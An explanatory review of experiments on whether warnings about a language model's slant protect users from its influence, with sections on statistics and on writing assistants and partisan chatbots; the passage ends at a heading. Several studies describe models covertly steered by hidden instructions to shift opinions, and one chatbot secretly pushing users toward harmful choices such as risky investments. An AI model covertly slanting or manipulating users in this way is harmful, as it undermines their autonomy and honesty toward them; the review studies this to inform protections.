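# Whether warning users about a language model's slant protects them from its influence

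## What slant, influence and protection mean, and how experiments measure them

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and writing assistants that suggest the next words of a text. Some models favor one side of a disputed question, either because their operator intends it or by accident in how they were made, and people who use such a model tend to shift toward its side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this effect. People wrote a short post about social media, and those who used an assistant whose suggestions consistently favored one side leaned further toward that side in a survey afterwards than those who wrote alone.

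The easiest remedy for a model's slant is to tell users about it. If a warning removes most of the influence, an honest description is enough to make a slanted model tolerable, and regulators can focus on how warnings are worded and placed. If warnings do little, someone has to change the model itself, which is harder and raises the awkward question of who decides what balanced output looks like. Experimental results so far conflict. Scientific American reported that warnings before and after the use of a biased writing assistant did not help, while some warnings about persuasive chatbots removed between a quarter and a half of the effect.

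### Slant, attitude shift and four kinds of notice

Slant means that a model's output consistently favors one side of a contested question. A single lopsided answer is not slant, and neither is consistently saying that the earth is round, because that question is settled. To measure slant, Jakesch and colleagues had raters label a sample of their assistant's suggestions, and 86% of the complete sentences supported the side the researchers had chosen.

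An attitude shift is the movement of a user's stated opinion toward the model's side, which researchers measure against the same person's earlier answer or against a control group. The definition specifies stated opinion because the evidence is nearly always a survey response. For example, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked people before and after a conversation how far they supported a policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. People answered each question on a slider from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three scores after reversing the second.

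The notices that might reduce the shift differ in what they tell the user and when. The invented examples below are for a chatbot that favors charging drivers to enter a city center.

| Notice | What the user learns | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Only that the text or conversation partner is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI system." |
| Slant warning | That the model's output is or may be biased, with or without the direction | "This assistant's answers about traffic may lean toward congestion charges." |
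| Intent disclosure | That someone has instructed the model to persuade, and of what | "A campaign group has instructed this chatbot to win your support for the congestion charge." |
| Debrief | The same kind of information as a warning, after exposure | "The assistant you have just used favored the congestion charge." |

A slant warning can be true of a model that nobody set up to persuade anyone. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT's training data skewed toward the party they opposed, which is a claim about bias rather than intent to persuade. Some warnings mention both. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed participants a general warning that described one-sided output and added that operators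 can prompt models to persuade. A longer version also named the position that the model would argue, which makes it an intent disclosure.

Most experiments that deceive people end with a debrief for ethical reasons. The debrief usually comes after the last opinion question. When it does, the experiment can't show whether the debrief changes people's opinions.

### Noticing a slant, being told of it, and resisting it

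Noticing a slant unaided, reading a warning about it and being less influenced by it are different things, and one can easily happen without the others. A user who reads a warning may believe it, doubt it or forget it. Someone may know that a chatbot is pushing a position and still find its arguments good, while someone who distrusts all chatbots may resist a slant without noticing it.

To test whether a warning makes people resist a model's slant, researchers randomly assign each participant to a slanted or a neutral model and, separately, to a warning or no warning. The four resulting groups are similar on average in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait, including unrecorded ones. If opinions afterwards differ by more than chance would produce, the model or the warning caused the difference. Researchers analyze all participants in their assigned groups, even those who skimmed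 the warning, so the result is the effect of showing a warning, which is all a company or regulator can do.

Many studies use only part of this design. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave everyone the same persuasive chatbot and randomized only the notice. They withheld the assignment from the chatbot's server so that the model could not adapt to it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomized whether the model was liberal, conservative or neutral. They gave no warnings, but asked people at the end whether they thought the model was biased.

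Using answers to a question like that last one to compare people who noticed with people who did not can mislead, because noticing happens during exposure and is not randomly assigned. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, about 10% of users noticed the imbalance when the assistant shared the opinion they later recalled having held, and about 30% noticed when it contradicted that opinion.

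An invented example shows how this can make noticing look harmful or protective when it has no effect. Suppose 50 of 100 users already agree with the model and 50 disagree, and they notice the slant at those rates, so 5 of the first group and 15 of the second notice. Users who already agree have little room to move and shift by 4 points, while the others shift by 16, whether or not they notice. The 20 who noticed then shift by an average of 13 points, against 9.25 for the 80 who did not, so noticing looks harmful. If the two shifts are swapped, because users who disagree resist the model, the averages become 7 points for those who noticed and 10.75 for those who did not, so noticing looks protective.

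Persuasion may also change what people notice. Users who have adopted the model's view may no longer find its output one-sided. If so, the people who report a slant are partly those who weren't persuaded.

Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate it with a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose an analyst compares only students whose political interest is low after the class. Those who took the class are then only the students it failed to interest. The group that did not take it still includes students whom it would have interested, so the class may seem to reduce voting. The bias can run in either direction and be of any size. Researchers also introduce it when they drop participants who cannot recall the warning. Of 75 experimental articles that Montgomery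 and colleagues checked in three leading political science journals, 46.7% had conditioned on something measured after treatment.

Comparing people who noticed the slant with people who didn't can still suggest a hypothesis, and Fisher and colleagues present their comparison as correlational because of these limits. Researchers can also measure a related trait before exposure, such as general suspicion of AI, but asking about it may put people on their guard and so change the result. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off formally. Researchers can't measure noticing itself beforehand, because people can't notice a slant they haven't yet been exposed to.

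### The protection rate

Experiments use different scales and topics, so a warning that saves 4 points in one of them may be better or worse than a warning that saves 7 in another. The protection rate puts them on a common footing. It is the share of the attitude shift that a warning removes:

protection rate = 1 − (shift of the warned group ÷ shift of the unwarned group)

Suppose an experiment with all four groups finds these average movements toward the model's side, on a scale from 0 to 100:

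| | Neutral model | Slanted model |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2 | 12 |
| Warning | 2 | 8 |

People moved 2 points even with the neutral model, so the slant accounts for 10 points without a warning and 6 with one. The protection rate is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The rate would be 0% if the warning did nothing, 100% if it cancelled the slant's effect, and negative if it increased that effect. It would exceed 100% if the slant ended up pushing people away from the model's side.

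Without the neutral column, a researcher would divide 8 by 12 and report 33%. It isn't obvious what belongs in that column, because even a non-directive AI can move opinion. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, included both a non-directive AI and a control group. On a scale from 0 to 10, one slanted version moved people by 1.13 points, the non-directive one moved them by 0.54 in the same direction, and the control group drifted by 0.22. The effect of that slant is therefore 0.59 points relative to the non-directive AI, or 0.91 relative to the control group. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how models influence views about policy, had its control group chat with the model about travel, because half of its topics concerned AI chatbots and merely talking to one might change what people thought about them.

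The protection rate also has weaknesses. If the unwarned group shifted by only 1 point, a random variation of half a point in the warned group's shift changes the rate by 50 percentage points. Even when the rate is fairly high, considerable influence can remain. In the example, the slant still moved warned users by 6 points.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no protection"

The warning in the invented experiment reduced the model's influence by 4 points. Whether a study can detect that depends on its size. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points (a usual measure of spread around the average) and each group has 50 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 12 points. This interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. It includes zero, so the result is statistically non-significant, but it also includes 10, which would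 be complete protection. With 800 people in each group, the same 4-point difference gives an interval from 2 to 6 points and a significant result, even though the warning is no more effective.

Reporting that the smaller study found "no effect" would be a common mistake. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding misread it as showing no effect.

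No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether it is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first choose bounds, such as 3 points either way. They then test two assumptions, that the notice helps by at least 3 points and that it harms by at least 3. If the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between the bounds, they reject both assumptions and conclude that the notice is practically equivalent to no notice.

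Suppose an AI label, tested the same way, reduces the model's influence by half a point. With 50 people per group, the 90% interval runs from about −6 to 7, so the result is inconclusive. With 800 per group, it runs from about −1 to 2, which is inside the bounds, so the label does next to nothing. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that an effect can pass both tests at once when a very large study detects a real difference that is too small to matter.

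The conclusion then depends on the bounds. Three points out of a 10-point shift is a protection rate of 30%, and a regulator who would welcome a 20% reduction should not accept bounds that treat it as negligible. Tighter bounds require more participants, however. By Lakens's calculation, ruling out effects beyond 0.2 standard deviations takes 429 people per group for an 80% chance of success, and halving the bound to 0.1 takes 1,713. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, with about 500 people per group, used 3.7 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and registered that figure before collecting data, which at least kept them from choosing the bounds to suit the result.

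### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean also distorts before-and-after scores. Survey answers are noisy, so someone whose settled opinion is 75 out of 100 may answer 70 one day and 80 the next. A study that admits only people who answer 80 or more will admit this person only on a day when they answer high, and their next answer will probably be lower even if their opinion hasn't changed. Francis Galton described this effect in the nineteenth century after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves.

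Persuasion experiments are prone to regression to the mean. DiGiuseppe and Robison kept only people who agreed at least moderately with an economic misconception, then had a chatbot argue against it. Orchinik and Rand had their model argue against whatever position a participant first took, except for people near the middle of the scale. In both designs, regression moves measured opinions in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments, so some of the apparent persuasion may come from noise in the first measurement.

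The size of this distortion depends partly on the time between the two answers. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, believers who instead chatted about something unrelated lowered their belief by only 1.40 points. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no drift in its control groups over five minutes, but at a follow-up more than two weeks later, ratings had fallen among the controls who started with high ones. The distortion is probably small for a single short session.

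Comparing warned with unwarned people is still valid, because random assignment gives both groups the same amount of regression to the mean on average. Orchinik and Rand note that, in their own results, the overall change is not a clean measure of persuasion but the effect of the warning is. Researchers can also adjust for each person's first answer, as *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* recommends when groups happen to start at different levels. Regression can still distort the protection rate, which divides the difference between the groups by the unwarned group's whole change. If the 2 points in the neutral column above were pure regression, a study without that column would report a protection rate of 33% when the true rate was 40%. In designs like these two, the published percentages are therefore more likely to understate a warning's protection than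 to exaggerate it.

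## Writing assistants that shift opinions, and the warnings that did not stop them

The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues showed that a writing assistant can shift its users' opinions, though it included no warnings. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They chose this question because people have mixed views on it and are willing to think it over. A third of the participants wrote alone. The rest used an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that resembled the predictive text in Outlook or Gmail. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, request another one or keep typing.

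Jakesch and colleagues slanted the assistant by placing a hidden instruction before each writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good or, for another group, why it is bad. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, however, the model's suggestions drifted toward the writer's view, so the researchers hid a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, the suggestions mostly kept the intended slant even when a writer argued firmly against it. The researchers expected most products on the market to be less strongly slanted.

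A separate group of 500 judges labeled the sentences that people had written, and the writers themselves answered a survey.

| Assistant | Sentences arguing social media is good | Sentences arguing it is bad | Writers who then said it is good for society | Writers who then said it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted against social media | 18% | 53% | 26% | 41% |
| None | 28% | 36% | 35% | 33% |
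| Slanted in favor | 45% | 25% | 45% | 25% |

Writing with the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence matched the assistant's slant. The texts shifted by about half a standard deviation in each direction, and the opinions people gave in the survey by about a fifth of one.

Some paid participants probably accepted the model's suggestions to finish sooner, since the texts of people who took less than 160 seconds leaned furthest toward the model's side. But the texts of people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still leaned that way by a third of a standard deviation. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. About one in four accepted no suggestions. Participants could also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the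 assistant's effect on opinions.

Few writers noticed the slant. Even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, 52% agreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", and 66% thought it knowledgeable. Only about a fifth of this group believed that it had influenced their argument. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who co-wrote the study, offers an explanation. He says that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" because writers feel that they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. Waldron also reports that the team repeated the experiment on a second topic and that the assistants again swayed people.

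The experiment could not show whether co-writing itself contributed to the shift. Writers with an assistant saw arguments that people writing alone did not, and those arguments alone might have caused it. The researchers also had no record of participants' earlier opinions. They avoided asking beforehand because people who have just stated a position may feel bound to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end to recall what they had thought earlier, and the assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation.

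### Co-writing compared with reading the same arguments

Four of the five authors later worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell, on two more experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

The first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) compared the effect of a slanted writing assistant with that of reading the model's arguments. In it, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing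 in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics, to hide the study's purpose.

On a scale from 1 to 5, writers with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments do not account for all of its influence.

The assistant shifted people's opinions more than the list did, but it is less clear why. People who read the list saw the arguments once, before they started writing. People with the assistant saw them repeatedly, when they had paused and needed something to say, and worded to fit the sentence they were writing. The comparison does not separate the effect of the act of writing from the effects of timing and repetition.

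Refusing an assistant's suggestions does not seem to be enough to escape their influence. Roughly 30% of the writers with an assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well. Comparing people who chose to accept nothing with everyone who wrote alone can introduce the post-treatment bias described earlier, but here the bias probably understates the shift. In the earlier experiment, writers who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so the group that accepted nothing probably contained a larger share of opponents of testing than the group that wrote alone. If so, it started further from the model's position and still finished closer to it.

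### A warning before writing and a debrief after it

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, added the notices and a measure of participants' opinions taken weeks before the writing task, which gave them time to forget their exact answers. Each person then wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others.

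Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who had to say whether the death penalty should be illegal. The participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while those who wrote alone did not. The control group's stability suggests that neither the passing weeks nor regression to the mean produced the shift. Participants again showed little awareness of this influence. Science News reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected outright the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

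Some participants received a warning before they started writing, and others received a debrief immediately after finishing, before they gave their final opinion. Neither reduced the attitude shift. The researchers had good reason to expect the notices to work, because their first experiment had shown that people rarely recognize the slant, which a notice could point out, and similar notices had succeeded in research on misinformation. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised" that the warning failed.

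The debrief's failure also matters for research ethics, because a debrief is supposed to undo the effects of a deception. After this one, participants' opinions stayed where the assistant had moved them, at least for the next few minutes.

The interpretation of this result depends heavily on what the notices told people, and the press accounts disagree about that. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying that they told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased", but it also describes the notice as a warning about possible misinformation. Science News compares the notice to the standard line that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

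A warning about errors differs from a warning about bias. A warning about errors invites people to check facts, and a one-sided suggestion can pass that check. The Eighth Amendment, for example, does prohibit cruel and unusual punishment. A warning about bias at least alerts the writer that the selection of arguments may be lopsided. Naaman's description is the most direct evidence of what the notice said, and by that description it warned about bias. None of the accounts indicates that it named the side the assistant would take. The experiment therefore counts against a general bias warning given once, before or after writing, but it is weaker evidence about a specific notice such as "this assistant will argue against the death penalty".

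### How much protection the result leaves possible

A warning can have a useful effect even when a study finds no significant difference. The news coverage doesn't give the group sizes, the spread of the answers, or the difference the researchers observed, but a rough calculation with assumed figures shows how large an effect a study of this size can detect.

Suppose the 1,097 participants were split equally into four groups of about 274: writing alone, with the assistant, with the assistant and the warning, and with the assistant and the debrief. Suppose also that unwarned writers' opinions moved by half a point on average, and that individual changes had a standard deviation of 1 point. If warned writers moved by the same average amount, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.17 to 0.17 points. The upper end of that interval corresponds to the warning removing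 a third of the shift.

Under these assumptions, the experiment had a better than 80% chance of detecting a warning that halved the shift, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one that removed a quarter of it. The null result would therefore be unlikely if the warning had removed half the shift, but fairly likely if it had removed a quarter. The chatbot warnings that worked removed between a quarter and a half, so limited statistical precision may explain part of the apparent conflict between the writing assistant and chatbot results.

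Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the notices failed to make "any dent" in the shift, and also that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" it. The second wording is safer because it leaves room for a small benefit.

The experiments also measured opinions only once after the task, so they can't show whether the shift lasts for weeks, whether months of daily use would add to it, or whether a warning that does nothing in the first hour helps later, when people think back on what they wrote. They were not designed to identify the psychological cause either. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a notice works only if it appears alongside the suggestions.

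### How suggestions change the order of writing

Knowing what writers do when a suggestion appears makes that idea easier to judge. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant. Immediately afterwards, they interviewed each person while replaying the session on screen, pausing at individual suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analyzed the keystroke logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Three of the four authors, Advait Bhat, Maurice Jakesch and Naaman, also worked on both the 2023 study and the one led by Williams-Ceci, so these findings about slanted autocomplete come from overlapping teams.

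In textbook models of writing, the writer recalls experiences and facts, forms an idea and then looks for words. Participants said in interviews that suggestions appeared before they had finished this process. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Writers stopped working out what they thought about social media and instead judged whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which took less effort.

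Several participants accepted sentences that they wouldn't have written themselves, because the sentences didn't contradict anything they believed. One planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health, since they "weren't wrong". Others took fluent prose as a sign of expertise. Two participants read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust the assistant, and then began pressing the tab key to accept suggestions before they had finished reading them.

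After accepting a suggested sentence, writers shortened it, swapped in words they used more often, or added a story from their own lives to support it, but they usually kept its main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing, in which people evaluate before they compose.

Participants felt in control throughout. They could reject or rewrite anything the assistant suggested, and they took this as proof that it had not steered them. One noticed having moved away from an initially neutral stance but didn't mind, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". However, participants could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

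The interviews also include a participant who noticed the slant without being warned. This participant, who was critical of social media, saw how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them. But the participant wrote counterarguments to them, so the suggestions still determined which points the essay addressed. Noticing the slant seems to have protected the writer's opinion but not the choice of points, though this is a single case and the writer disagreed with the assistant from the start.

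The logs support the interviews on several points. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues simulated how long suggestions would have been on screen for people writing alone and got 72 seconds, so they attribute at least the extra 37 to 42 seconds to reading and judging suggestions.

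They also sorted the texts into 20 topics. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. When they counted only words the writers had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Addiction and distraction, for instance, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it.

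These correlations overstate the assistant's influence to some extent. Its suggestions continue the writer's own text, so a person who has already started writing about addiction will see more suggestions about addiction. The systematic difference between what the two groups wrote about is more convincing, because participants were randomly assigned to the critical or the favorable assistant.

Bhat and colleagues dropped incomplete logs and sessions with unusual writing or pause times, which left 91% of the people who wrote alone and 83% of those with an assistant. The assistant itself affects how long people write and pause, so even the groups in that comparison may no longer be fully alike.

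Naaman told Science News that, because of this research, he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This restores the older order of writing, in which people come up with ideas and then evaluate them. None of these experiments tested whether writing first protects people's opinions.

### Disclaimers at the moment of decision

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also tested warnings in a writing task, using newer models and a different kind of distortion. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced a version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the text in only 23% of cases, and usually very little. In 63% of cases they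 preferred the AI version to their own, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

Readers who did not know which version they were seeing judged the people who wrote the AI-assisted paragraphs to be more extreme and much more confident. The models pushed writers further in whatever direction they already leaned, which is exaggeration rather than slant in the sense used here. Most writers said they would not want this exaggeration.

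Röttger and colleagues then recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up disclaimer. One version warned that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", another mentioned welcome effects such as clearer writing, and a third mentioned both kinds of effect. Writers had to acknowledge the pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing which version they preferred. None of the disclaimers had a reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred the AI's version.

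This test addresses one objection to the Williams-Ceci experiment, that participants may have forgotten the warning. The disclaimer here was specific and appeared immediately before each decision, so forgetting can hardly explain its failure. But it did not point to any particular sentence, and the researchers measured what writers did with the text, not whether their own opinions changed.

The result is also imprecise. If the four groups were equal, each had about 167 writers, and with three paragraphs per writer, a rise in the editing rate from 23% to 28% could easily have gone undetected. Röttger and colleagues suggest that "user-facing interventions" cannot curb unwelcome distortions, but their data support this only for pop-ups that describe a general tendency.

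### Notices attached to each message

The closest test of Williams-Ceci's suggestion is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them toward a harmful goal, such as taking large risks with their money. Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

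People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a scale from 0 to 100, and people with the tags moved 3.3 points. The protection rate was 78%, far higher than any seen with writing assistants.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to autocomplete. The tags disclosed an intent to manipulate and the methods used, which is much more than a slant warning discloses. The chatbot also had instructions to back off whenever a participant resisted, whereas an assistant like the one in the 2023 experiment would have kept pushing. If the tags prompted people to object, the chatbot would have pushed them less, so some of the 78% may reflect weaker pressure rather than stronger resistance.

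The tags were also more accurate than any product could currently make them. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it was about to use, and the interface displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly agreed with theirs.

A writing assistant with an accidental slant has no such plan to display, and accidental slant is common. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years. The researchers used automatic classifiers to score the stance of each text before and after. Models from all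 five families tested shifted posts in consistent directions. One of Google's open models, for example, made posts about feminism more favorable to it, whichever side the writer had taken.

Warning users about such a slant requires knowing its direction, which asking the model for its opinion does not reliably reveal. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the views that models expressed when asked and the direction of their edits. For example, the models expressed favorable views of atheism but tended to make other people's posts more hostile to it, so a warning based on their stated opinions would have described the wrong slant.

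## Whether users who notice a chatbot's partisanship are influenced less

A warning about a model's slant can help only if knowing about the slant helps. Some users notice a slant without a warning, so researchers can test this by comparing how much the model influences them and other users. Fisher and colleagues did this with partisan chatbots and concluded that users who noticed the slant were influenced no less. Other researchers now repeat the claim. For example, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment for "little mitigation from merely recognizing bias". The experiment is good evidence that partisan chatbots shift opinions, but it provides very little evidence about whether noticing the slant protects people.

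### An opinion task and a budget task

The 299 participants, 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans, each used one of three chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before every message, the researchers added a hidden instruction for the chatbot to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen. The partisan instructions also specified which side to take on the topic and banned giveaway words such as "liberal" or "Republican". The researchers had compared several wordings and picked ones that produced a strong slant without making it obvious. Participants knew only that they would be working with AI language models.

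In the opinion task, people used the chatbot to learn about two obscure topics, one that conservatives tend to support and one that liberals tend to support. The conservative topic was either unilateralism in foreign policy or covenant marriage, a marriage license that requires counseling beforehand and makes divorce harder. The liberal topic was either zoning for multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants. Few people have firm views on these topics, and people commonly use chatbots to look up something unfamiliar. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about each topic before and after the conversation, and they had to send at least three messages. About 81% began by asking what the topic was.

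In the budget task, participants played the mayor of a city with leftover money to divide among public safety, veteran services, schools and welfare. The researchers classed the first two as conservative priorities and the last two as liberal ones. The chatbot commented on each participant's first proposal, the two discussed it, and the participant submitted a final budget. Almost half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, compared with about 6% in the opinion task.

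### Shifts toward the other party's side

The table gives the results of the opinion task for the partisan chatbots relative to the neutral one. Positive numbers mean a shift in the conservative direction, and an asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Participants | Conservative-supported topic, liberal chatbot | Conservative-supported topic, conservative chatbot | Liberal-supported topic, liberal chatbot | Liberal-supported topic, conservative chatbot |
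|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.85 | 0.98 | 0.01* | 1.44 |
| Republicans | −0.79 | 0.19* | 0.20* | 1.42 |

These are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, which is used for outcomes that have an order but no fixed spacing. A coefficient of 1.44 means the odds of moving at least a given distance in the conservative direction were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one.

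Democrats moved toward the conservative chatbot's side on both kinds of topic, and Republicans moved toward the liberal chatbot's side on topics that conservatives usually support. Republicans who used the conservative chatbot on those topics moved no further than those who used the neutral one, probably because they already agreed with it.

The liberal chatbot had no measurable effect on the topics that liberals support, because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in that direction. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people had no party cues on such obscure questions and reacted to whatever stood out. For example, a conservative may like the Lacey Act because it carries criminal penalties. On these topics, a user could correctly identify the liberal chatbot as partisan and still have no extra influence to resist.

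The budgets changed as well. The next table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot took the other party's side.

| | Public safety | Veteran services | Schools | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | +3.0 | +5.5 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | −6.6 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +3.4 |

Compared with their first proposals, participants in each group moved a little over 8% of the money to the other party's priorities. The Democrats' changes were significant relative to people who used the neutral chatbot for veterans and schools, and the Republicans' were for public safety and schools.

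### Why slant carried by framing is hard to spot

Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4 label each budget conversation using a list of 23 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to fear. The three chatbots did not differ significantly in their use of these techniques (p = 0.07), and a second list gave a similar result. All three, including the neutral one, relied mostly on appeals to values, appeals to authority, repetition and oversimplified claims about consequences.

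The chatbots clearly differed in framing, meaning which aspects of an issue they emphasized. The liberal chatbot talked more about fairness and equality than the neutral one, and the conservative chatbot talked more about security. The researchers checked 5% of GPT-4's labels and found about 95% of them reasonable, but they did not look for techniques that GPT-4 had missed.

In one published conversation, for example, a Republican asked the conservative chatbot about multifamily zoning and began to like the idea because it would give people more places to rent. The chatbot agreed that it could, then added that opponents worry about overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. When the participant suggested that expensive buildings might avoid these problems, the chatbot again reported opponents' arguments. The participant thanked it for raising new points and decided against the zoning,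 moving from "agree" to "strongly disagree". The chatbot had not stated an opinion or said anything plainly false.

To notice this kind of slant, users have to recognize what is missing, which requires knowing the other side's arguments. People looking up an unfamiliar topic usually don't know them. Tone doesn't reveal the slant if a neutral chatbot uses the same techniques, and a polite tone may hide even open disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots either agreed or disagreed with participants, who were less likely to recognize the chatbot's stance when it disagreed. The researchers suggest that its respectful manner made the disagreement less obvious.

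Wise and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of framing. They had 336 people discuss US defense spending with a chatbot that favored an increase, favored a decrease or stayed neutral, and they designed all three to give the same accurate facts. On an 8-point scale, support for spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favored an increase, fell by 0.44 with the one that favored a decrease and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the chatbot that favored an increase differed significantly from the neutral one.

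Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone can shift preferences. However, they also instructed the two slanted chatbots to convince the user, so the experiment tested framing combined with deliberate advocacy. They also report that some people reacted against a chatbot whose values clashed with their own. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot that argued for less spending, 12 favored more spending afterward. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who used the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance.

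### What "detecting the bias" meant

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the AI models they had used "were biased in any way". Of the 188 participants who used a partisan chatbot, 101 (54%) answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", which the researchers counted as detecting the bias. The share was the same among Democrats and Republicans.

The question did not ask which side the chatbot favored, so someone who mistook the liberal chatbot for a conservative one, or who believes that all AI is biased, would count as having detected the slant. The first version of the paper, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, reported higher detection rates, 64% for Democrats and 67% for Republicans. Those figures match the published counts if they include people who correctly judged the neutral chatbot to be unbiased. On that reading, subtracting the 101 people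 who detected a partisan chatbot from all the correct answers leaves 94 among the 111 people with the neutral one. The other 17, or about 15%, thought it was biased, which gives an idea of how common general suspicion of AI was.

Participants also answered the question only once, after two opinion topics and a budget task. Some may have noticed the slant only during the last task, or only when the question raised the possibility. Those participants could not have used that knowledge to resist the chatbot earlier.

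### Why the test could miss even complete protection

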